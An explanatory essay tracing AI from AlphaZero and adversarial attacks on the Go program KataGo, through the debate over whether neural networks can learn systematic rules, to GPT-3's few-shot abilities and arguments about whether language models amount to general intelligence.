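Deep Blue's method didn't work for Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Go has far more legal moves than chess, but the larger difficulty, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), was that nobody could write down successful rules of thumb for judging a position. The solution was to have a program learn to judge positions itself.

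DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in a large collection of human games, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* reports that Lee had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but one of its moves in the second game persuaded him that it was creative.

AlphaZero, its successor, used no human games at all. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), describe how it learned from the rules alone, starting with random moves:

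1. A neural network receives a position. It gives a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).
2. A search simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network considers probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often.
3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one, and repeats this for both sides until the game ends.
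4. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its values come closer to the actual results, and its probabilities come closer to the search's choices.

The fourth step makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v the value the network predicted, π the search's probabilities for the moves, p the network's probabilities and θ its weights. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. After a draw it would be 0.04. The second term is large when the search gave a move a high probability and the network gave it a low one, and the third penalizes large weights. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves the network's guesses. The next search then starts from those better guesses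 and finds better moves again.

After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against the engine Stockfish. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, an advantage of only about 50 Elo points. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), and 61% against an earlier version of itself at Go. AlphaZero examined 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because its network directed the search to a few promising lines. These matches were fairer than those in the preliminary paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), because each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move instead of a fixed minute per move.

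*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong. This is true of the method, which used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the method produced three narrow systems. The network that learned chess, for example, could not play shogi.

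Someone who measures breadth by what a system can learn might give AlphaZero more credit, but its training method needs exact rules, a clear result and a computer that can play out the task millions of times. Medicine offers none of these, because nobody can simulate treating a million meningitis patients and use exact rules to determine which ones recovered. AlphaZero also needed a lot of experience to learn. Each network trained on about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats, whereas an adult can pick up a new card game in an evening. DeepMind acknowledges in its own account that very highly skilled systems often fail when the task changes slightly.

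### Beating Go programs with bad Go

AlphaZero played these matches against other programs. The conclusion that it was better than every human rests on its wins against programs that beat people. This reasoning is usually reliable, but in a later case in Go, the last player in such a chain beat the first.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

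The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play much better than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million continuations per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker was such a terrible Go player that amateurs beat it easily.

The attack induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker gradually surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost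 never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, in case that local processing caused the weakness. The researchers then trained new attackers against each repaired system.

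| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Continuations the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions added, version of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions added, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the attackers received different amounts of training. The first two repairs made attacks take more compute, and KataGo became very good at stopping any particular attack it had trained against. But new versions of the ring still worked, although people find the differences between them trivial. Another attacker won 91% of games at a lower search setting with a quite different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

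Whether KataGo is superhuman therefore depends on the definition of the task. It is better than any person against opponents who try to play well, but if the task is to beat any opponent, a human expert who knows about the rings is better than KataGo. A performance level is an average over the situations that usually come up, so a program with a very high average can still fail in situations that a novice would handle correctly.

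Human champions may have blind spots too, but nobody can look for them by playing thousands of games against a frozen copy of a champion. People do have an advantage once someone has found the weakness. According to Tseng and colleagues, it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring, whereas KataGo still lost to variations on it after training on many examples.

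## 1988 to 2022: the argument that neural networks could not reason

KataGo's trouble with the ring illustrates a common complaint that neural networks handle cases resembling their training examples but don't learn the rule behind them. The complaint matters most for reasoning, because someone who has learned a rule of grammar or logic can apply it to words they have never seen. From 1988, a series of critics argued that neural networks could not do this.

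Neural networks had already fallen out of favour once. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest ones had severe limits, and they doubted that more complex ones would do much better. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. By then researchers could train networks with several layers using back-propagation, which compares the output with the correct answer and works backwards through the layers, adjusting each weight to reduce the error. Supporters of this approach, called connectionists, hoped to explain the mind without the symbols and rules of Newell and Simon.

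### Systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought neural networks could not reason. In their 1988 paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they pointed out that nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. They called this systematicity, meaning that the ability to have some thoughts comes with the ability to have certain related ones. A tourist learning from a phrase book, by contrast, could memorise the English for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position.

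Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by supposing that thoughts have reusable parts. A mind that can combine symbols for John, loving and the girl into "John loves the girl" can also combine them into "the girl loves John". The networks they had in mind consisted of simple connected units, and a whole thought might correspond to a single unit. A researcher can label that unit "John loves the girl", but the label doesn't affect what the network does, and no part of the unit stands for John. A network could therefore have this unit and lack the one for "the girl loves John".

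The same contrast applies to logic. A machine that writes expressions on a tape can follow the rule that whenever "P and Q" appears, it writes P. This works for any P and Q, however long they are. In a network, a unit for "A and B" might switch on a unit for "A", but getting from "C and D" to "C" takes another connection, and having the first doesn't guarantee having the second. Such a network could draw the conclusion from premises with three or five parts but not from those with two or four, or even, Fodor and Pylyshyn added, only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays, whereas human minds don't have gaps like these.

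The argument has four steps:

1. Human thought is systematic.
2. A mind that builds its thoughts from reusable symbols, using general rules, will be systematic.
3. A network without such symbols may or may not be systematic, depending on its connections.
4. Reusable symbols are therefore the better explanation of human thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that somebody could build a network with a matching unit for every such pair of thoughts. They objected that connectionists would then have to explain why nature produces only networks of this kind, and that the only known mechanism that could ensure this was a system of symbols. They also accepted that a network could run a symbol system, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do, but they thought the symbols would then explain thinking and the network would be a hardware detail.

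This is a good argument about how to explain the human mind, but it doesn't limit what a machine can do. An engineer who wants a machine that reasons can accept one that became systematic through training, even if its design didn't guarantee that it would.

### The connectionist reply

*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by having the network implement a language of thought, they have no alternative to the theory they set out to replace.

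A related argument for reusable symbols is that people can in principle understand endlessly many sentences, which they could not have stored one by one. In 1986 the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that this ability is essential to human thinking, since people struggle with even moderately nested sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory, and that people easily follow some other sentences with many nested parts, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. They added that the argument from systematicity doesn't depend on this dispute, because even a mind with a limited range of thoughts can be systematic.

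In 1990 Paul Smolensky answered the challenge more directly by proposing a way for a network to combine a person with a role without a separate unit for each combination. Suppose the pattern for John is (1, 1, 0) and the pattern for the agent, the person who loves, is (0, 1, 1). Multiplying each number in the first by each number in the second gives a grid with the rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which represents "John is the agent".

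Now let the girl be (0, 0, 1) and the person loved be (1, 0, 0). Adding the grid for the girl in that role gives the whole thought:

| Thought | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| The girl loves John | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

Multiplying each row by the agent's pattern and adding up the results shows who does the loving. The first thought gives (2, 2, 0), which is twice John's pattern, and the second gives (0, 0, 2), which is twice the girl's. No single unit stands for John, yet any network that can hold one of these thoughts can hold the other.

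Smolensky's scheme shows that step 3 doesn't apply to every network that spreads its representations over many units. A defender of symbols can answer that the grid is a symbol structure in an unusual format. That may well be true, but then the dispute is partly about what to call the grid. To reason, the network must also have a way to apply rules to what it has stored about who did what to whom.

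### Copying a number

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the objection more precise by training networks on rules with variables. A variable is a placeholder, so a rule with variables applies to anything that fills it. For example, English speakers can add "-ing" to any verb, including an invented one. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus 2003) gives the example of "outgorbacheving", which Boris Yeltsin might have done to Mikhail Gorbachev.

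The simplest such rule is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. Marcus illustrated it with four examples:

| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

Nearly everyone who sees these examples expects 1111 to give 1111. But all four inputs are even binary numbers, because they end in 0. Marcus used only even numbers to train a network with a separate unit for each digit. When he then gave it 1111, the network generally returned 1110.

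The reason lies in how back-propagation changes the weight of a connection:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending unit

The input unit for the last digit was 0 in every example, so the weights leading out of it never changed. The weights leading into the last output unit did change, but only in response to that unit's own errors. Its correct answer was always 0, so the network learned to always produce 0 there. Learning to copy the first three digits made no difference to the fourth.

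Marcus acknowledged that the network's answer fits the data, since the last digit had never been 1. People give a different answer because they assume all four columns follow the same rule.

To test whether the network failed only because it had never used the last input unit, Marcus trained another network to either copy a number or invert it by swapping the 0s and 1s, depending on an extra input. He trained it to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers but to copy only the even ones. Its training therefore included plenty of numbers ending in 1, but it still couldn't copy 1111.

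In a similar test using language, Marcus trained a network to predict the next word on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". People complete "a blicket is a ..." with "blicket", but the network did not, even after training on other sentences that contained the word.

Babies seem to do better. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables that followed a pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". When the babies then heard new syllables, they paid attention for longer to "wo fe fe", which broke the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which followed it. This suggests that they had learned something about the pattern itself. But people don't always generalise so freely. In another team's experiment, adults who learned to correct their aim with a computer mouse at one or two spots applied much less of the correction further away.

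### Three different claims

Critics of neural networks often moved between three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Networks cannot represent rules with variables | One network, even with weights set by hand, that applies such a rule to every input it can receive |
| Networks cannot learn such rules from data | One network that learns a rule from examples and applies it to kinds of input that its training left out |
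| Networks will not learn such rules reliably | Trained networks that make no more errors than a stated group of people, across many rules and unfamiliar inputs |

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had already disproved the first claim in 1943, when they showed that networks of simplified neurons can carry out logic. A unit that adds up two inputs and fires when the total reaches 2 computes "and". If it fires at 1 instead, it computes "or". A negative weight can supply "not", and any digital circuit can be made from these three operations. Rumelhart and McClelland wrote in 1986 that such units can do everything a general-purpose computer needs except provide unlimited memory. Marcus agreed that networks can represent rules. For example, a network will copy any number, odd or even, if each input digit connects to the matching output digit with a weight of 1.

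The second claim is harder to judge. Marcus's result follows from the equations, but it applies only to networks that spread a variable over several units and learn by back-propagation or a similar method. If one unit represents the whole number by its level of activity, the network has only one weight to learn. A few examples will set that weight to 1, and the network will then copy odd numbers as well as even ones. But such a simple network can learn little else. It could not learn a phone book, for instance, because the numbers in it follow no rule.

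Later work confirmed that how a network encodes its input strongly affects how well it generalises. Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, found that the encoding markedly affected whether networks extend the identity function to new inputs. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) compared two encodings on a related problem, recognising when two things are the same. The network could not generalise beyond its training set when each item had its own unit, but it could do so partially with a distributed encoding, in which each item is a pattern over many shared units. This makes sense because "rose" and "blicket" share no units in the first encoding, so nothing the network learns about one can affect the other.

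A network can also use the same weights in several places. If one set of weights handles all four digits, whatever the network learns about the first three applies automatically to the fourth. Image-recognition networks share weights across a picture, and language models share them across the positions in a text. Marcus could fairly reply that the designer has built in part of the answer by making the columns follow the same rule. But this builds in much less than the rule itself, which the network still has to learn.

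One clear success would refute the second claim. The third depends on error rates, so a few successes or failures cannot settle it. Testing it also requires a human baseline, because people break rules they know, for example when they forget to carry a digit in long multiplication. The third claim matters most to anyone deciding whether to rely on a system, and it is the one that later tests of reasoning addressed.

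### Are symbols built in or learned?

By 2022 the argument was about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended deep learning in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, published in the magazine *Noema*. They agreed with Marcus that human-like AI would have to manipulate symbols. They saw the question as whether engineers must build this ability in or a network can learn it.

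Browning and LeCun connected this to an old dispute about whether people are born with the ability to manipulate symbols. Nativists think they are, and that language and mathematics grew out of this ability. Browning and LeCun preferred the opposite order, in which people invented words, maps and numerals to cooperate, and each child learns to use them through general learning abilities. If people learn symbols from the world around them, a network might too.

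Browning and LeCun's evidence came from the language models GPT-3 and LaMDA, which showed some ability in logic, mathematics and combining ideas without any symbolic rules from their designers. This is evidence that the models learned to use symbols, but it doesn't show that they contained discrete ones. Browning and LeCun doubted that the lists of numbers inside the models should count as symbols. Surprisingly, Marcus was more willing to see symbols there. He had written that the list of numbers a network uses for each word looks much like a computer's code for a letter.

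Browning and LeCun admitted that these abilities were unreliable. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could produce a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher in glasses and a tropical shirt. But when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. The parts were right but the connections between them were wrong, which is much the same problem as confusing "John loves the girl" with "the girl loves John". Browning and LeCun regarded such failures as obstacles that could be overcome. Critics had said that networks were stuck because they could not compute certain functions, then because they were too hard to train, then because they needed too many labelled examples, and each time researchers had found a way around the problem.

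In August 2022, Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that symbol manipulation could "of course" be learned and that he had never denied it. He thought a network that learned to manipulate symbols would still be a hybrid of the two approaches, because how a mechanism works is a separate matter from where it comes from. He also called it a weak induction to argue that deep learning would overcome future hurdles because it had overcome past ones, comparing this to expecting the prices of start-up companies to keep rising because they always have.

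He was right about the induction. Critics had been too hasty before, but that didn't show they were wrong this time. He divided systems into those that have symbol manipulation from the start, those that can acquire it, and those that cannot acquire it even with adequate training. He tentatively placed deep learning in the last group, partly because Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. That supports the claim that the networks of 2022 didn't reliably learn rules like those of multiplication, but it doesn't establish that they couldn't learn them.

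### From an argument to a forecast

In November 2012 Marcus wrote that deep learning methods were "likely to face challenges in acquiring abstract ideas like 'sibling' or 'identical to'", though he expected them to be useful as one part of a larger system. He repeated this prediction in a 2018 essay in Nautilus, which also records a much more optimistic one by Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu. Ng suggested in 2016 that AI could already do, or would soon be able to do, almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in November 2020: "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything."

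Earlier that year, researchers at OpenAI had reported that language models improved steadily as they grew and trained on more data. If this continued, training ever larger networks on ever more data, known as scaling, might be enough to produce general intelligence. Marcus rejected this idea in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay explained why scaling would not lead to AGI.

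He gave four reasons. The OpenAI results measured how well models predicted words, which he distinguished from comprehension. The trend was only an observation, and it could end. Models larger than GPT-3 had started to falter on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Finally, in a 2021 competition at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, a program based on symbols had beaten the best deep learning entries three to one. The competition was good evidence of which approach was ahead at NetHack that year, but not of what networks would never learn.

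The forecast was based on the older argument that general intelligence requires applying rules to unfamiliar cases, while networks do well only on cases similar to their training examples. On this view, making networks larger doesn't change how they learn, so scaling should stall before it reaches general intelligence.

The argument's weak point is that more training data changes which cases are unfamiliar. If Marcus had included enough odd numbers in the training data, his network could have learned to copy them by the same method. A language model trained on an enormous amount of text will likewise find fewer tasks unfamiliar, even if it never learns a rule in Marcus's sense. How far this can go depends on how many important tasks remain outside the training data, which experiments on four-digit numbers cannot show. The forecast was also hard to test, because it had no deadline and "genuine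 comprehension" is difficult to measure. Browning and LeCun disagreed with Marcus on other points, but they agreed that scaling alone would not produce human-like intelligence.

In March 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made a stronger prediction in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). They wrote that the hoped-for moment when machines surpass human minds in insight and creativity "has not and will not — and, we submit, cannot — occur" while programs like ChatGPT dominate AI.

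Their main reason was that such programs describe and predict but do not explain. A program might predict that an apple will fall, but an explanation also covers what would happen without gravity. They added that children learn grammar from very little data because they are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. They asserted that language models learn languages impossible for humans just as easily as human ones.

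If language models can learn languages that children cannot, there is good reason to doubt that they learn as children do. But that is little reason to expect them to perform badly, since learning additional languages doesn't make a system worse at English. The point about explanation is more relevant, but Chomsky and his co-authors largely assumed that a system trained to predict text could not learn to explain anything. Predicting the next line of a physics textbook may require some grasp of the explanation in it. They did offer one example that anyone could check, suggesting that a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to people, when it means that there is no point in talking to him.

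The researcher Walid Saba made the most sweeping claim, when o1 was OpenAI's latest reasoning model. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published by Communications of the ACM, he wrote that language models "will never be able to perform high-level reasoning", whatever their size or training data. He compared a network that evaluates 3 × (5 + 2) to a fuzzy lookup table that finds the most similar sum it has seen. A network that worked like this would fail on unfamiliar sums, but Saba did not show that training can produce only lookup tables. Marcus's copying network, with its hand-set weights, shows that networks can do more than look up similar examples.

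## 2020 to 2026: language models and the claim of general intelligence

Language models began to attempt almost any task that someone could describe in words, at a time when critics were arguing that there were things neural networks could never learn. MYCIN and Deep Blue had each matched or beaten experts at one kind of work and could do nothing else, whereas the first large language models could do many things but few of them well. Some researchers decided that these models already had general intelligence, and others thought the idea absurd.

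### How one model can attempt many tasks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the tokens so far and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the following quantity, averaged over an enormous amount of text:

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens so far)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the probability was only 0.01. To write, the model picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

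The model can learn translation and arithmetic without explicit instruction, because predicting text often requires both. Suppose a web page contains the list "cheese, fromage; bread, pain; apple". The best guess for the next word is "pomme", and predicting it requires some French and recognizing that the list pairs English words with French ones. Anyone who later types a similar list will get a translation.

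*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes in-context learning, in which a language model does a new task using instructions or examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Previously, researchers usually fine-tuned a model for each new task, changing its weights with thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets without fine-tuning. They gave it an instruction alone, an instruction with one example, or as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100.

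"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks it had met in training. Its best evidence of learning came from artificial puzzles. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word that had a random space or punctuation mark inserted between each pair of letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with many. Text like this is probably rare on the internet, so the model can hardly have memorised the answers. But some of the improvement may have come from the examples making the instruction clearer, as they would for a person.

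### GPT-3's arithmetic

GPT-3 could attempt a wider range of tasks than it could do well, as its arithmetic results show. It had to write the exact answer without a calculator, and the table gives the percentage it got right. The first column of results comes from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), and the others come from Brown and colleagues.

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
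| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.2 |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |

Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the sums. Its mistakes also suggested that it was calculating, because it often failed to carry a 1. Accuracy depended heavily on size. The next largest model they tested, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit sums right only about half the time.

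But GPT-3 hadn't reliably learned the method taught in school either. If it had added column by column, with the same small chance of error in each, its 80.2% accuracy on three-digit sums would imply about 93% accuracy per column and therefore about 69% on five-digit sums, but it scored only 9.3% on those.

One reason is that GPT-3 processed numbers as tokens rather than as individual digits. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a research survey, explains that a fixed vocabulary of tokens splits large numbers in unpredictable ways. Models of the time also did better with numbers that were common in their training text. For example, GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, which people like to write because of their pattern. Performance depended on how familiar the case was, as the symbolic critics had predicted.

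A later model overcame this limit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four openly available models on simple addition and subtraction. Llama 3 8B, which is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size, got every answer right. None of the four models was fine-tuned for arithmetic, so better training in predicting text was enough for these problems.

GPT-3's other results were just as uneven. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, it scored 65.2%, while the average applicant scored 57%. People trying to tell its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it could almost never read a word spelled backwards, even after many examples. Anyone who can write a news article can do that, though GPT-3 processed text as tokens, which are often several letters long, rather than letter by letter.

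### The claim that AGI had already arrived

By October 2023, ChatGPT and its competitors had made language models familiar to the public. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay in *Noema*, argued that these models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig had once directed research there. They listed five ways in which the models were general:

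- Topics: the training text covered anything people had written about online.
- Tasks: the same model could answer questions, summarise, translate, explain and make decisions.
- Modalities: many models handled images as well as text, and some handled sound and video.
- Languages: large models could converse in dozens of languages, and translate between pairs for which they had seen no example translations.
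- Instructability: a user could describe or demonstrate a new task in the prompt.

The argument depends mostly on the last of these, in-context learning. Engineers choose in advance what a narrow system will do and spend much of their effort preparing data for it. In-context learning extends a system's range from the tasks its designers thought of to any task a user can describe.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to remember the language models of 2023 as the first AGI, just as people now regard ENIAC, a computer from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could follow instructions with loops and conditions, which earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer could not. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but said that removing every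 flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence, "a whole other project".

They were right that perfection is too much to ask, since no person would meet that standard. But a model could be much better than those of 2023 without being perfect. A legal assistant, for example, wouldn't need to be superintelligent to avoid inventing court cases.

The ENIAC comparison is also limited because computers and language models are general in different senses. ENIAC was slow, but it was general-purpose in an exact sense: with enough time and memory, it could in principle carry out any computation that any other computer can. A language model will accept any request, but it may answer wrongly however long it runs, and no theorem establishes which requests it can handle.

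### Were the critics too attached to logic?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggested four reasons why most commentators disagreed with them: reasonable doubts about the tests, loyalty to other theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. For the second reason, they pointed to critics such as Chomsky and Marcus, whom they placed in the tradition of Newell and Simon. They thought these critics started from the theory that real intelligence needs explicit symbols and logical reasoning, and so took each failure of a language model as proof of a fundamental flaw.

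Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that logic had never worked well in ordinary life. For example, the seemingly valid inference "If the chair is red, it is not blue" fails for a chair that is both red and blue. They added that neural networks can learn symbolic representations and can in theory approximate any function a computer can compute.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguished two kinds of criticism. They rejected the first, which is that a system must be built in a particular way to count as intelligent, however well it performs. If a test isn't good enough, they argued, the remedy is a better test. The second is a prediction that a method won't work, and it is wrong if a system using that method passes a well-made test.

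That distinction is useful, and the diagnosis fits Chomsky's March 2023 essay fairly well. It fits Marcus less well, because he had accepted for years that networks can represent rules. The theoretical point about approximation doesn't undermine his position either, since training may not find a suitable network even if one exists. Even if every critic had been attached to logic for bad reasons, the models might still have lacked general intelligence.

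In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and Ernest Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of moving the goalposts. Marcus had defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. By this standard, which doesn't depend on whether intelligence needs symbols, the models failed mainly on reliability. They couldn't dependably count, obey the rules of chess or multiply five-digit numbers, which Marcus said his nine-year-old did better, although their training text presumably explained all three.

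Marcus and Davis were especially scornful of the claim that the models were competent at nearly any information task that can be done in words and scored. They offered counterexamples such as cross-examining a hostile witness and understanding a full-length book. They also asked how anyone could know, before AGI existed, that its most important parts were in place.

Some of their other arguments were weaker. They pointed out that graphics chips, which were designed for video games, turned out to be useful for training neural networks, and that this doesn't make the chips AGI. But someone must write a program for each new use of a chip, whereas a language model needs only a description of the task. They also said that if the models were AGI, everyone would use them for everything. A general system needn't be the best tool for each job, though. For example, accountants have general intelligence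 but still use calculators for arithmetic.

### Levels of AGI

Much of this argument was about whether breadth is enough for general intelligence. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought breadth was necessary but had to come with a stated level of performance. If a model can do mathematics but often gets it wrong, they wouldn't count mathematics towards its generality. Their framework, Levels of AGI, rates narrow and general systems in separate columns on the same scale.

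| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs for a computer system |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
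| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. In written English, for example, they compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. The general column covers a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but excludes physical work.

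Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, they judged that the leading models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated them Emerging AGI. This rating partly supports both sides of the *Noema* dispute, since it classes the models as general but at the lowest level.

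The difficulty is in the word "most". Morris and colleagues declined to set a percentage, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also wrote that to show that a system is not an AGI at some level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken strictly, that comes close to requiring every task. An invented profile shows how much depends on this:

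| Task | Percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Solving set mathematics problems | 99 |
| Writing a short program | 96 |
| Translating a letter | 95 |
| Summarising a report | 93 |
| Answering questions about tax | 91 |
| Writing a job advertisement | 90 |
| Reading a graph | 70 |
| Planning a week's work | 55 |
| Booking travel on an unfamiliar website | 30 |
| Learning from last week's mistakes | Cannot do it |

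Of ten tasks, the system reaches at least the 90th percentile on six, the 50th percentile on eight, and an unskilled person's standard on nine. If "most" tasks means more than half, it is an Expert AGI. It is a Competent AGI if the threshold is 80%, and an Emerging AGI if the threshold is 90%. If it must do every task, it isn't an AGI.

The choice of task list also matters. Suppose a tester replaces "translating a letter" with twenty tasks, one per language, and the system reaches the 95th percentile in all of them. It now reaches at least the 90th percentile on 25 tasks out of 29, or 86%, so its rating under the 80% rule rises from Competent to Expert even though the system hasn't changed.

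If the list of tasks includes enough specialised work, even a Competent AGI would have broader abilities than any human ever has, because nobody has been better than half the specialists in every field.

Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, accepts that breadth and performance are both continuous, so any threshold for AGI is arbitrary. He still thinks the human level is a natural threshold, because a machine that could do nearly everything people do would be more like a new worker than a tool. In early 2026, he concluded that AGI had not arrived by that standard. The best systems knew more languages than anyone alive and could finish programming tasks that take several hours, but they were worse than almost anyone at managing projects that last more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom. GPT-5 had reached 57% on the AGI score, a separate measure built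 from ten human cognitive abilities.

Todd compares AI with specialists because employers hire specialists. That makes sense for predicting economic effects, but less sense as a test of general intelligence, which most people have even though they specialize in at most one or two things.

### The *Nature* commentary

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, built their case on exactly this point. In February 2026 they published a commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, quotes Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are large language models.)

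Chen and his colleagues asked for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. They did not ask for perfection, mastery of every task, or a mind that works like a person's, because no individual human meets the first two and the third seemed to them a prejudice. They then considered three tiers of evidence:

1. Holding an ordinary conversation. People in a 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
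2. Performing like an expert, for example by winning gold medals at olympiads or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields.
3. Making revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever do.

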